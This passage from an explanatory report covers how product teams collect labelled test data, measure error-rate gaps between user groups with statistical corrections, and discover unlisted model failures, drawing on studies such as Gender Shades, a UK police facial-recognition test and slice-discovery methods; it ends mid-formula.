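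Participants tended to favour sets with low translation scores, low familiarity and few training sentences relative to user requests. They all read the sentences too, and found that some promising topics were mostly spam, pornography or automated messages. One participant would have given explicit content lower priority than uses such as helping small businesses, while another thought the team should treat it like any other content if users were translating it. Participants also wanted to save the professional translators for complicated failures. An engineer suggested fixing simple patterns by generating variations of existing sentences, such as the same sentence for every day of the week.

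The study didn't compare Angler with another tool, so it can't show that Angler leads to better choices. It does suggest that a team should read a sample of any challenge set before paying someone to label it.

### Planning for diversity before collection

Angler finds gaps after a product has users, while *Designing Data* is about avoiding them earlier. Hopkins and colleagues interviewed 24 people with experience of machine learning and data collection at a large technology company. Many had trouble predicting which properties of the data would matter, and early projects often collected data from whoever was easiest to reach.

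The paper proposes three steps. Before collection, the team fills in a form about its make-up and gets back a list of groups that no team member belongs to. It then writes down the distribution it expects for each property, such as age. During collection, a dashboard overlays the actual distribution on the expected one. After training a first model, the team computes familiarity scores to decide what to collect next. Unlike Angler's, these scores come from the trained model's activations in the layer just before its output, so they are specific to that model.

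The researchers tried this on a model that uses a phone's motion sensors to tell which hand its owner is typing with. Based on the planning questions, they recorded phone size, hand size and nail length, and had people type while walking, sitting, standing and lying down. They collected 1,455 sessions from 33 people in three waves.

The first wave included nobody over 38 and no Black or Indigenous participants. Later waves improved the spread of ages but only partly corrected the racial imbalance. The share of left-handed people matched the US population as planned, but the researchers later decided that matching the population was the wrong goal. Left-handed people probably type very differently, so the model might need as many examples from them as from right-handed people.

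To test whether this variety mattered, they compared models trained on every group with models trained with one group left out, using the same amount of training data and the same test. The models trained on every group were more accurate overall, and their accuracy varied less across groups. A model trained without examples of people typing with the left hand while lying on their right side did worse than guessing on that case. Leaving out an activity or an age group generally hurt performance more than leaving out a hand size, gender or race.

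The familiarity scores were useful but needed human judgement. The least familiar 0.1% of the data included faulty recordings, one of them probably made when somebody dropped the phone, and good recordings from rare combinations, such as an Asian woman with small hands and a large phone. The scores did not distinguish between the two, so deleting everything unfamiliar removed both. This helped later training less than having a person remove only the faulty recordings. When the researchers replaced some of the most familiar data with new data resembling the least familiar, accuracy rose for the weakest groups and fell slightly for some of the strongest.

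With 33 participants, some of these combinations can only have included one or two people. The researchers kept each typing session entirely in training or entirely in testing, but the same person could appear in both. Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Skin Tone in the Wild* that models can exploit this overlap by memorising individuals. The results are good evidence that leaving a condition out of the training data is harmful, but weaker evidence of how well the model would work for someone who wasn't in that data.

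### Labelling people

To compare groups of people, a team needs to know who belongs to which group. It can ask them or have annotators judge from the data. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, say that self-report is suited to learning how a product works for people with a given identity, and annotation to learning how it responds to a given appearance. The photo feature needs both. Users have to report whether they have any sight, because only they can say. Annotators can label the skin tone of strangers in the pictures, so that the team can test whether the feature describes them differently by skin tone.

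Meta's Casual Conversations v2 combines the two. *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) describes 26,467 videos of 5,567 paid participants in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, the Philippines, the United States and Vietnam. Participants could choose whether to supply each of seven attributes, including age, gender, language and disability, and could withdraw their data at any time. Annotators added four more, including skin tone and vocal pitch, and judged pitch from the sound alone so that the speaker's appearance would not influence them. The first version, from 2021, had 3,011 people, all in the United States. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021) used it to show that prize-winning deepfake detectors did worse on people with darker skin. The second version covers more of the world but still has no one from Africa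 or Europe, and most participants are under 40.

FHIBE has fewer people (1,981), but they come from 81 countries and areas, and 44.7% of the images are from Africa. Participants described most of their own attributes. Sony asked for pronouns instead of gender identity because pronouns are usually public. It asked for ancestry instead of race because racial categories differ between countries.

Across eight kinds of computer vision task, models most often did worst on groups that were older, had darker skin or had African ancestry, but the results varied widely. RetinaFace was weakest on men with fairly light skin and African ancestry, while another face detector was best on women with the same skin type and ancestry. A company therefore can't assume that its model does worst on the same groups as another model. In a separate test, the image-describing model BLIP-2 sometimes gave stereotyped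 answers, including "prostitute" and "drug dealer", to a neutral question about a person's job.

Skin tone shows how uncertain an annotated label can be. The older Fitzpatrick scale was designed to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. It has six types, and the two darkest were added later. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites evidence that people, especially those with darker skin, find the Fitzpatrick scale less inclusive than other scales. The newer Monk scale has ten tones and describes appearance. Casual Conversations v2 has labels on both scales, and FHIBE uses Fitzpatrick.

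Annotators disagree more when a skin tone scale has more tones. When Matias and colleagues had three annotators label 1,000 people on the Monk scale, the annotators agreed exactly 38.8% of the time and were within one tone 88% of the time. Lighting makes labeling harder because strong light can make the darkest tone look like the third lightest. A team studying dim photos should therefore label skin tone from a well-lit picture of the same person, if it has one, because labeling from the dim photo may lead it to mistake an effect of lighting for an effect of skin tone.

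Annotators' backgrounds also affect how they label skin tone. Schumann and colleagues had photographers in India and the United States label the same pictures. For one person, those in India tended to choose tones 3 to 5, while those in the United States tended to choose 5 to 7. In a larger experiment, they collected 25 labels per image from annotators in Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines. For all but one of the people pictured, the median label was within one tone of the label chosen by Ellis Monk, who created the scale. They recommend collecting at least ten labels per image, two from each of five regions, rather than the usual three.

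A team could merge the ten skin tones into three bands so that fewer disagreements matter. But broad groups can hide differences within them, as *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) points out. For example, one well-known dataset of faces has only two groups, "pale" and "not pale".

Collecting group labels also conflicts with privacy. A company can't find out whether its product fails people with no sight unless it knows which users have no sight, and many people would rather not give that medical information to a phone maker. Sony collected disability status for FHIBE but published only totals, so nobody outside the company can use it to compare models by disability. For the photo feature, a reasonable compromise would be to pay a panel of blind and low-vision people who agree to share their photos and their level of sight, and to collect no such labels from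 ordinary users.

Getting people's consent and paying them also creates problems. Sony lets people withdraw at any time without returning the money and promises to replace their images where it can. This means the test set will slowly change, and a team has to record which version it used for each score. Payment also attracts fraud, especially when vendors offer more for groups that are hard to recruit. Sony removed 3,848 images that might not have shown the person who submitted them. It then checked a sample of 400 of the remaining people and still found 14 of them elsewhere online.

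### How many photos are enough

Suppose the photo feature gets 6% of descriptions wrong for users with some sight, and the team wants to know if the rate for users with no sight is as high as 9% (invented figures). With too few photos, a gap of that size could easily be luck, or luck could hide it. The number needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

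The two error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, the chance that the test reports a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting the gap if it is real. With error rates of 6% and 9%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0564 + 0.0819) / 0.0009, or about 1,210 photos per group.

| Error rates to tell apart | Photos needed per group |
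|---|---|
| 6% and 7.5% | 4,390 |
| 6% and 9% | 1,210 |
| 6% and 12% | 360 |
| 6% and 24% | 60 |

Many published tests are much smaller. Elobaid used 120 samples per group for images and sound and 20 for video. That was more than enough to show that the model Qwen 2.5 Omni guessed age to within five years for 66.7% of people in their thirties but only 8.3% of those aged 70 or over. But if one group's error rate were 6%, the other group's would have to be about 17.5% or more for a test with 120 photos per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

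The formula assumes that every photo is independent and every group label correct. Photos by one person tend to succeed or fail together, because they share a phone, a home and a way of holding the camera. To allow for this, the team multiplies *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of photos per person and *r* is the correlation between their results. With six photos each and a correlation of 0.2 (invented), the team needs twice as many photos, or 2,420 per group. Wrong group labels also increase the number needed. If the groups are equal in size and a random fifth of the photos in each are labeled as the other, the measured rates become 6.6% and 8.4%, and the team needs about 3,360 photos per group to detect the smaller gap.

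Comparing combinations of axes takes many more photos than comparing each axis separately. To compare five regions, the team needs 5 × 1,210 = 6,050 photos. If the collection is balanced, the team can use the same photos to compare two levels of light, two levels of sight and three phone models. To compare every combination of the four axes, it needs 5 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 60 groups and 72,600 photos. Those would cost about $78,000 at GeoDE's price per image and $2.2 million at FHIBE's. FHIBE has 1,234 groups when divided by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone. The median group has nine images, and the largest has 1,129, which is still fewer than 1,210.

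No team can test every combination of conditions properly, so teams have to choose which ones to prioritize. Dim light and users with no sight should be tested together because they are likely to coincide. Phone model and region can probably be tested separately unless errors in the first results suggest otherwise.

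## Measuring performance gaps between groups of users

Once a team has test sets with group labels, it can compute how often the product fails for each group, which researchers call disaggregated evaluation. The team chooses the error that matters to the user, computes its rate for each group, adds an uncertainty interval to each rate, corrects for the number of comparisons, and checks what else differs between the groups. A mistake at any step can lead the team to report a false gap or miss a real one.

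### Choosing the error

For photo descriptions, the simplest measure is the share that human raters mark wrong. Many features also make yes-or-no decisions, which can be wrong in two ways. Suppose the photo feature warns users when a food packet lists nuts. The false positive rate is the share of packets without nuts that trigger a warning, and the false negative rate is the share of packets with nuts that trigger none. Two groups can have the same overall error rate even though one group's errors are mostly needless warnings and the other's are mostly missed warnings. A missed warning is far worse for someone with an allergy, so the team should compare false negative rates first.

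Users also need to know how far to trust the warnings they hear. A model is calibrated if its scores match how often its predictions are correct. Of the packets it gives a 70% chance of containing nuts, 70% should contain them, and this should hold within each group of users as well as overall.

These measures generally can't all be equal across groups with different base rates, which here means that different shares of the packets they photograph contain nuts. Suppose the feature's false positive and false negative rates are both 10% in each of two regions.

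| Per 1,000 packets (invented figures) | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Packets with nuts | 500 | 100 |
| Correct warnings | 450 | 90 |
| Missed warnings | 50 | 10 |
| False warnings | 50 | 90 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 90% | 50% |

Only half the warnings in region B are correct, because so many more packets there have no nuts and can trigger a false warning. The team could require a higher score before warning people in region B, which would make the warnings more reliable, but the feature would miss more packets that contain nuts.

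*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) gives a general proof for scores, and the core of it is short. Let *b* be a group's base rate, *x* the average score of its packets with nuts and *y* the average score of its packets without. If the scores are calibrated, their average over the whole group equals the base rate:

*b* = *b* × *x* + (1 − *b*) × *y*

This rearranges to *b* / (1 − *b*) = *y* / (1 − *x*). If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, so is the right-hand side, and the base rates must therefore be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *x* is 1, *y* is 0 and the fraction is undefined. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) concludes that without equal base rates or perfect prediction "you can't have it all", and that somebody has to choose which measure to equalise.

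Unequal false positive rates may not be unfair in themselves. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that using one threshold weighs false positives against false negatives in the same way for everybody, and that the real unfairness comes from miscalibrated scores. Its example is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be rearrested. If a score of 8 meant an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for Black defendants, a Black defendant with that score would have a 40% chance of being a false positive, against 20% for a white defendant. This is a good argument against adjusting thresholds just to equalise false positive rates. A product team still needs to know those rates, because users who get many false warnings may start to ignore them, whatever the cause.

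### Attaching an interval

Of the 10,000 photos in the test set, suppose 120 show people with the darkest skin tones, and the feature describes 17 of them wrongly (invented figures, like the rest of this example). That is 14.2%, compared with 6.0% for all photos. With only 120 photos, chance could have moved the figure a long way, so the team should report a range. The Wilson interval suits small samples because, unlike the simplest formula, it never gives a rate below zero:

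[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of photos, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 9.0% to 21.5%, well above the overall rate of 6.0%. If the team repeated the test many times with new samples, roughly 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

The formula treats every photo as independent. If 20 users each took six of these photos, with the same correlation of 0.2, the interval would widen to 7.5% to 25.1%.

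Treating multiple recordings from the same speaker as independent can change a conclusion about performance gaps. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, reanalyzed the errors of five companies' speech recognition systems on 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. When they treated the recordings as independent, they found that particular combinations of race and gender affected the error rate beyond the separate effects of each. After they averaged each speaker's results into one number, the differences by race and by gender remained, but the evidence for this extra effect disappeared.

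### Correcting for the number of comparisons

If a team tests 40 slices at the 5% significance level and none has a real performance gap, it should expect two false alarms on average. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. Real slices overlap, which changes that probability but not the average.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 40 slices is tested at 0.125%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the tests aren't independent. At that level, the confidence interval for the 120 photos becomes 6.8% to 27.3%, which still excludes 6.0%. If the team also accounts for having six photos per user, the interval widens to 5.0% to 33.9%, which includes 6.0%, so the evidence for a gap is no longer conclusive.

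Strict corrections for testing many groups at once miss more real gaps. A milder correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps the team reports. It makes sense when a false alarm takes only an afternoon to check. The team can also avoid much of the loss by writing down a few comparisons in advance, based on its list of feared failures, and correcting only for those. It can treat any other gap as a lead and test it again on new data.

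### Checking what else differs

The photos of people with the darkest skin tones may differ from the rest in other ways. Suppose 42 of the 120 are dim, which is 35%, compared with 10% of the whole test set. The feature gets 24% of all dim photos wrong and 4% of all bright ones. If skin tone made no difference, the team should expect this many errors:

42 × 0.24 + 78 × 0.04 = 13.2

Given the lighting in this group's 120 photos, the expected error rate is 11.0%, which accounts for 5.0 of the 8.2 percentage points between this group and the overall rate. The other 3.2 points come from fewer than four extra errors. At the expected rate, chance would produce 17 or more errors about one time in six, so the team can't tell whether skin tone has an effect separate from lighting.

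Finding that lighting is the cause does not resolve the problem, because people who photograph friends and family with dark skin still get a wrong description 14.2% of the time. Herlihy and colleagues likewise say that a benign explanation does not lessen the harm but does help in choosing a fix.

The team also has to measure lighting carefully. If it calls a photo dim whenever the average pixel is dark, a close-up of a dark-skinned face may count as dim even in a well-lit room. Adjusting for dimness would then remove part of the effect of skin tone. A reading from the phone's light sensor would avoid this. Content is another possible cause, because people may be harder to describe than packets. To check, the team should compare these photos with photos of people who have lighter skin.

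### Small and intersecting groups

Herlihy and colleagues used a sample of 5,000 hospital patients with diabetes, including 2,689 women. Of these women, 620 were over 80, and only six of those were Hispanic. Almost half of the 32 combinations of race, age band and gender contained fewer than 25 patients. Analysts usually leave such groups out or merge them into a category like "other".

An alternative is to combine the group's own result with what the other groups show. The simplest way, called shrinkage, moves each measured rate towards the average:

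estimate = average + *w* × (measured rate − average), with *w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)

Here *σ*² is the variance that chance adds to the group's measured rate, and *τ*² is the variance of the true rates across groups. Suppose the average error rate is 6% and the true rates have a standard deviation of five percentage points. A group with three errors in 10 photos has a measured rate of 30%, but its *w* is only 0.31 and its estimate is 13.4%. A group with 300 errors in 1,000 photos has the same measured rate, but its *w* is 0.98 and its estimate is 29.5%.

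Structured regression, the method that Herlihy and colleagues propose, also uses the properties that groups share. If the feature does badly on dim photos and on German text, a team can make a reasonable guess about dim photos of German text even if it has only five. The method predicts each group's rate by starting from a baseline and adding an adjustment for each of the group's properties and one for that exact combination. It chooses the adjustments that make this total as small as possible:

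sum over groups of (predicted rate − measured rate)² / *σ*² + *λ* × (sum of the absolute sizes of the adjustments)

The first part keeps the predictions close to the measured rates, especially for large groups, whose *σ*² is small. The second part is a penalty that sets an adjustment to zero unless the data support it. If *λ* is zero, each group gets its own measured rate, and if *λ* is very large, every group gets the same rate. The analyst picks a value in between by holding out part of the data and seeing which value best predicts that part.

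To test the method, the researchers treated about 74,000 hospital admissions as the whole population and drew 20 samples of 5,000 from it. Structured regression and two kinds of shrinkage came much closer to the true rates than calculating each group's rate separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Structured regression also gave intervals up to 20% narrower that contained the true value about as often as they should. An earlier Bayesian method gave even narrower intervals, but they missed the true value too often.

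All these methods pull extreme results towards the middle. In the speech data, structured regression lowered the estimated error rate for Black men, who had the highest, and raised it for white women, who had the lowest. If a small group has a severe problem of its own, the estimate will understate it. A team should therefore also look at the raw counts, and use the estimates mainly to decide which groups need more data.

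A finding of no significant gap can also be misread as evidence that no gap exists. The researchers found no significant variation in false negative rates across the patient groups, but concluded that their sample was too small to show whether the model served every group equally well.

### Measuring the wrong thing

A careful comparison between groups is no use if the measure the team uses to judge the model is biased. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the model, which did not use race as an input, predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year.

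The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The model was well calibrated for cost. Among patients with mid-range scores, the average cost was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, and the costs were also close in the top 5% of scores. An analyst who compared the groups only on cost, the quantity the model predicted, would have found hardly any bias.

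The researchers then compared the scores with patients' health. At the score where the hospital enrolled people automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse-controlled blood pressure and diabetes at the same score. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicted cost accurately was bound to underrate how sick Black patients were. The researchers suggest barriers to getting care and lower trust in doctors as possible causes of the lower spending.

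To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally sick. In this simulation, the share of Black patients in the automatically enrolled group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained new models on different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. The second model was only somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

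Doctors made the final decision for many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. The researchers estimate that this share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random among those with similar scores.

The photo feature's team could make a similar mistake by counting errors from users' complaints. Suppose the true error rate is 6% for users with some sight and 9% for users with no sight. If users with some sight notice and report half of the errors they encounter, and users with no sight only a fifth, the measured rates would be 3.0% and 1.8%. The product would seem to work better for users with no sight, even though it fails them more often. Confidence intervals and statistical corrections would not reveal this, so the team needs raters who can see the photos to count the errors.

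### Gender Shades and the companies it named

The best-known measurement of this kind is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photo of their face. It broke the results down by gender and skin type together. Random guessing would be wrong half the time on this task, and the highest error rate among the products was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

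The first audit named the companies it tested as IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the maker of Face++. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini tested the companies' products again on the same benchmark (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). All three had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 points. The researchers also tested two companies that the first audit had not covered.

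| Company in the 2018 retest | Overall error rate | Error rate for darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.66% | 31.37% |
| Kairos | 6.60% | 22.50% |

The contrast suggests that being named made the companies act, but the evidence is limited. The comparison covered only five companies, and the researchers had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so those two may also have been improving. The three named companies knew which benchmark they had failed, and may have improved more on it than on other photos. Still, they reduced the gap within months, so it can't have been an unavoidable limit of the technology.

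### Police facial recognition in the UK

In December 2025 the British government published a test of the software that police use to search for suspects' faces. Police forces run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photos, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). An officer submits a picture, perhaps from a security camera, and the software returns the photos that resemble it most. A match threshold sets how similar a photo must be to be returned. The software tested was a 2020 version of a Cognitec product, which the company has since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

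The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, photographed 401 volunteers for *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photos, with equal numbers from each combination of gender and three ethnic groups. In 3,513 searches the volunteer was in the database, and the laboratory measured how often the software found the right person. In another 3,914 the volunteer was not in it, so any match above the threshold was false.

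| Match threshold | Right person found, all | False matches, all | False matches, Black women | False matches, white women | False matches, Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% | 26.8% |

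The size of the gap depends on the threshold and on whether it is expressed as a ratio or a difference. At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate for Black women is about 100 times the rate for white women, the comparison that appeared in the press. At 0.70, it is only about five times as high, but the difference grows from 10 percentage points to 57, and far more searches produce false matches. The factor of 100 is also very uncertain, because the 0.1% rate for white women probably comes from a single false match in about 800 searches. The rate for Black women at 0.80 is more certain, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly 5% to 15%, far above the rate for white women.

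Reporting results by ethnicity alone would have hidden the gap between Black women and Black men. At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was 5.5% for Black volunteers overall, but 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches, but it found 97.9% of Asian volunteers, 91.3% of white volunteers and 86.9% of Black volunteers. A missed match may leave a crime unsolved, while a false match can make a suspect of somebody whose photo is in the database. When the laboratory earlier tested another system, NEC's NeoFace, a significant imbalance in false matches also appeared only at lower thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

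The laboratory did not correct for multiple comparisons because it considered this unnecessary. Its two tables of significance tests contain 12 main comparisons, so the Bonferroni threshold would be about 0.004. The differences in false matches between ethnic groups, and between Black women and Black men, would easily remain significant at that threshold, but the overall difference between women and men (*p* = 0.025) would not.

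A more serious weakness is that the laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. Smaller tests are less likely to find significant differences, so they make a system more likely to pass. At a match threshold of 0.85, the false match rate was 1.2% for Black women and 0.0% for white women. The laboratory did not consider this difference significant, but it could affect many people over thousands of searches.

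Who gets falsely matched also depends on whose faces the police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results as if the searches had the same demographic mix as arrests in England and Wales. Black women were about 1% of the people arrested but 9% of the top-ranked false matches at a threshold of 0.70. White men were 69% of the arrests and 29% of the false matches.

Police leaders had known about the bias for more than a year. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold after hearing of the bias in September 2024, then reversed the decision the next month because forces complained of fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. That drop doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost, because some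 of the missing matches would have been false.

The Home Office and the police refused to tell the reporters which threshold was in use. But the Home Office's summary states that, at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, this rate reaches 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the gap in false matches is large.

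The Home Office said it had bought a replacement that can run without significant differences between groups, and that trained staff check every match before anyone acts on it. In November 2026 the police inspectorate cast doubt on that check. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that inspectors found the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some investigators did not know that a match does not count as evidence. Some users had also submitted blurred pictures, which the laboratory had deliberately excluded from its test.

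## Finding failures that nobody listed

A team that tests along its chosen axes learns only about failures it had already thought of. In the Apple interviews, one model's errors seemed to depend on the length of a man's beard, but the annotations recorded only whether he had one. The error rate for all bearded men would hide this pattern, even in a large sample. To find it, the team would need to label beard length, which it would do only if it already suspected that length mattered.

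Adding the label is also difficult. *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning* (2023) describes why beard length is hard to mark in ordinary photos. Length can vary across a single beard, and the angle of the head can hide part of it, so the researchers told annotators to record the longest part. No team can do this for every property that might matter. Robertson and colleagues point out that a model may fail on a group, such as "men wearing thin framed glasses", that matches no social category.

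The photo feature could have a failure of this kind. Suppose 200 of the 9,000 bright test photos show pills in foil packs, and the feature gets 80 of them wrong because the foil reflects the light. (These figures, and all those for foil packs below, are invented.) This 40% error rate is ten times the rate for bright photos overall, but none of the team's five axes, from lighting to the user's sight, separates foil from cardboard.

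### Slice discovery

Slice discovery algorithms look for such groups in a test set that has right answers but no labels for the groups. The whole process has four steps:

1. As in Angler, a separate model turns each photo into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its contents.
2. A clustering program groups photos that have similar vectors and similar errors.
3. Someone looks at each cluster with many errors and describes what its photos share, such as "pills in foil packs".
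4. The team collects fresh photos that match the description and tests the model on them.

The description is a hypothesis until the team compares accuracy on the new photos with accuracy on all photos. If the feature is right on 94% of all photos but only 62% of new photos of foil packs, the gap is 32 percentage points, and the hypothesis holds.

The best-known early algorithm is Domino. Hazy Research's *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino* (2022) gives the example of vintage cars, which an image dataset is unlikely to label separately from other cars. Domino gets its vectors from a model trained on pictures and their captions, so pictures and phrases share the same space. It clusters images by their vectors, their correct labels and the tested model's predictions. It can then describe a cluster with the candidate phrases whose vectors lie closest to it, but the description can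 only be right if the right phrase is among the candidates. *What could go wrong?* (2024), which also describes failures in sentences, concedes that its fixed set of candidates might omit unexpected causes.

### Whether people draw the right conclusions

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera et al., 2023) tested whether people could form correct hypotheses from such clusters. The 15 participants were computer science students with some machine learning experience. The model had to detect objects in everyday photos, and the researchers used five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, they took four clusters from Domino, four from a newer algorithm called PlaneSpot, and four random samples of photos in which the model had missed the object. The random samples were the baseline, because an engineer with no special tool would probably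 look through errors in no particular order.

Each participant saw 12 of these 60 sets without knowing which method had produced them. For each set, they looked at 20 photos with the model's errors outlined in red, described the group the model did badly on, and marked the photos that matched their description. Three participants saw each set, which gave 180 descriptions.

The researchers then searched the test set for photos matching each description and found at least 15 photos for 136 of the 180 descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photos was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on photos of that object in general.

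| Source of the photos | Correct descriptions | Average number of photos fitting the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's lead over the random errors was statistically significant, although participants found both algorithms' clusters easier to describe. Even with Domino, about a quarter of the descriptions were wrong, and a team that acted on those could spend its data budget on a problem the model didn't have. The study provides little evidence about the rarest conditions, because the 44 descriptions with too few matching photos were excluded.

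A description can fit a cluster well and still be wrong about the model. Of the two algorithms' descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all their descriptions. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the algorithms look for errors and may pick the worst photos from a group that the model generally handles well. A cluster might contain 20 foil packs, 18 of them misread, even though the feature reads hundreds of others correctly.

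People also see different things in the same photos. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' 40 clusters, and all three descriptions differed for 30%. With the foil packs, one person might blame the reflections, another the small print and a third the pills. A team should have several people describe each cluster independently and test every distinct description, correcting for the number of tests.

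### Searches that use language models

Domino groups the errors first and leaves the explanation until later. Language models make it practical to start with a long list of possible explanations and test each one. GH-ESD, a method from Apple, does this for object detectors. As Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, describe it, a language model suggests conditions that might cause failures, partly from a description of the task ("bicycle at night") and partly from captions of sample images. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, then judges how well each object in the test set fits each condition:

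score = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

Here *a* and *b* are the model's raw scores for answering "yes" and "no". If a condition causes failures, errors should become more common as the score rises, so GH-ESD keeps only conditions that show this trend. It rejected the plausible condition "very distant cars" because the errors followed no consistent trend.

For the test, three computer vision researchers described 42 kinds of failure, half of them for object detection, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. On average, 73% of the ten objects that GH-ESD ranked highest for each detection failure were examples of that failure, compared with 63% for the best earlier method, HiBug2, which combines simple tags. GH-ESD's 102 conditions covered 90% of the failures the researchers described, while HiBug2's 3,666 combinations of tags covered 71%. On an older benchmark with misleading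 backgrounds, GH-ESD scored 64% to 69% and Domino 24% to 27%.

The main test can't show whether GH-ESD finds failures nobody listed. The researchers replaced every error outside the experts' categories with a correct answer, so the only failures left to find were ones the experts had already described. The conditions suggested from the task description scored 62% on their own, and those from the captions only 21%. Most of the success therefore came from something close to brainstorming, which may miss the same failures that a human list would.

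Once somebody has noticed a few related errors, the team has to find the rest. Active slice discovery trains a small classifier to recognise members of such a group, or slice. The method repeatedly selects an example, often one whose classification is uncertain, and a person labels whether it belongs. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested this on online comments, using the internal representations of the language model Llama 3.1. For comments to which readers had reacted with "disagree", the best classifier reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 labels out of a possible 12,504. A team could build a challenge set with few labels this way. But people had already defined every slice in the experiment, so it did not test whether the method can discover new ones.

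ProbeLLM writes new test questions instead of searching an existing set. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, start it with questions from public benchmarks. At each step, a language model either writes a question on a new topic or varies an earlier question, and it can use web searches and computer code to check the right answer. To decide which earlier question to build on, the program calculates a priority for each:

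priority = failures / tries + *β* × √(log(*N*) / tries)

"Tries" is the number of new questions that grew out of this one, "failures" is how many of those the target model got wrong, and *N* is the number of tries for the question one level up. The first part favours questions that have led to many failures, the second favours questions that the program has rarely tried, and the constant *β* sets the balance between them.

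Huang and colleagues ran ProbeLLM on 12 language models and grouped the failures it found into clusters. For Llama 3.1 8B, ProbeLLM's failures formed 19 clusters, while the failures on existing benchmarks formed four. ProbeLLM's clusters averaged 13 failures and the benchmarks' about 60, so each source had about 240 failures in total, and the higher cluster count is evidence that ProbeLLM's were more varied. When the researchers mixed equal numbers of failures from the two sources, few clusters contained both, which means that many of ProbeLLM's failures were of a different kind from those on the benchmarks. Each test case cost less than ten cents.

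Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, went further and trained a model to ask difficult questions about photos. A target model answers each question, a third model judges the answer, and the questioner receives this reward:

reward = *s* × (*d*₁ + *d*₂) × *v* × *w* − *c* × (1 − *v*)

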